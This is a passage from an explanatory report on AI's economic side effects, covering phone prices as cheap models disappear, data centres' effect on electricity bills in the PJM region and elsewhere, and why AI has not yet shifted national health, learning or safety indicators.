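The rise in the average phone price exaggerates the increase for any one model, because cheap phones are disappearing from the mix. If a shop sells one phone for $150 and another for $650, the average is $400. If it stops selling the cheap one, the average rises to $650 even though no phone costs more. IDC expects about 180 million phones under $200 to be sold in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Many of their buyers live in poorer countries, and some can only get online by phone, so demand for AI may leave them without access to it.

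Memory and software prices together have risen enough to push up overall US inflation, according to Carollo and colleagues. Households may also face higher borrowing costs. The building boom came when the economy was already close to full employment, so in Furman's simulation the Federal Reserve sets higher interest rates, which make mortgages more expensive and discourage home construction.

### Electricity bills

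Data centres can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a power company has fixed costs of $1 billion a year for its lines and substations and sells 10 billion units of electricity a year, so each unit carries 10 cents of those costs. A data centre then buys another 2 billion units a year. If connecting it adds $100 million a year to fixed costs, the charge falls to about 9.2 cents, because the costs are spread over more units. If connecting it adds $400 million a year, the charge rises to about 11.7 cents.

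Two 2025 studies separate the effect of data centres on electricity costs from other causes, and they reach opposite conclusions. In one, Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of the PJM grid in the eastern United States, recalculated the 2025–26 results of an auction in which PJM pays power plants to be available when needed. It attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total to existing and expected data centres. That is roughly $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, though businesses and the data centres themselves pay part of it.

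Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared electricity prices across US states from 2019 to 2024. Inflation-adjusted prices tended to fall in the states where demand grew fastest. Where prices rose, the main causes included the cost of replacing old poles and wires, damage from storms and wildfires, and the price of natural gas.

Both can be right, because Wiser and colleagues studied years when many grids had spare capacity, so new customers mostly helped to pay for existing equipment. PJM's auction took place after supplies had become tight, when extra demand raised the price paid to every power plant. As more data centres open, PJM's experience is probably the better guide for grids with little spare capacity. The effect on bills also depends on whether regulators make data centres pay for the lines and power stations they need.

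Neither study attributes any grid savings to AI. Any such savings would have to come from uses like better wind forecasts and faster connection studies, and no operator has yet reported that these have lowered household bills.

### Health, learning, safety and waiting times

Productivity is only a rough guide to how well people live, so direct measures of health, learning, safety or waiting times would be better evidence. Researchers have not traced changes in any national indicator of these outcomes to AI.

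The main reason is that these uses of AI are still too small to move national figures. Driverless taxis cover far too few miles to have caused the fall in American road deaths. If one pupil in ten used an AI tutor and gained 0.06 standard deviations, as students in the Tennessee trial did, the national average would rise by 0.006 standard deviations, too little for any national exam to detect. Claims of shorter waits come from single offices, such as Wisconsin's licensing agency, and national queues depend far more on staffing and budgets.

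Hurricane forecasts come closest to being an exception, since AI has made them more accurate. But accuracy measures the forecasts rather than their effect on people, and deaths in a season depend mostly on which storms make landfall and where.

Breast cancer screening in Sweden may provide the first national result. Some regions have adopted AI-supported reading of mammograms before others, and Sweden records cancers in a national register. Researchers could compare interval cancers, and eventually deaths, between regions that adopted it early and late, with data on many more women than any trial could enrol.
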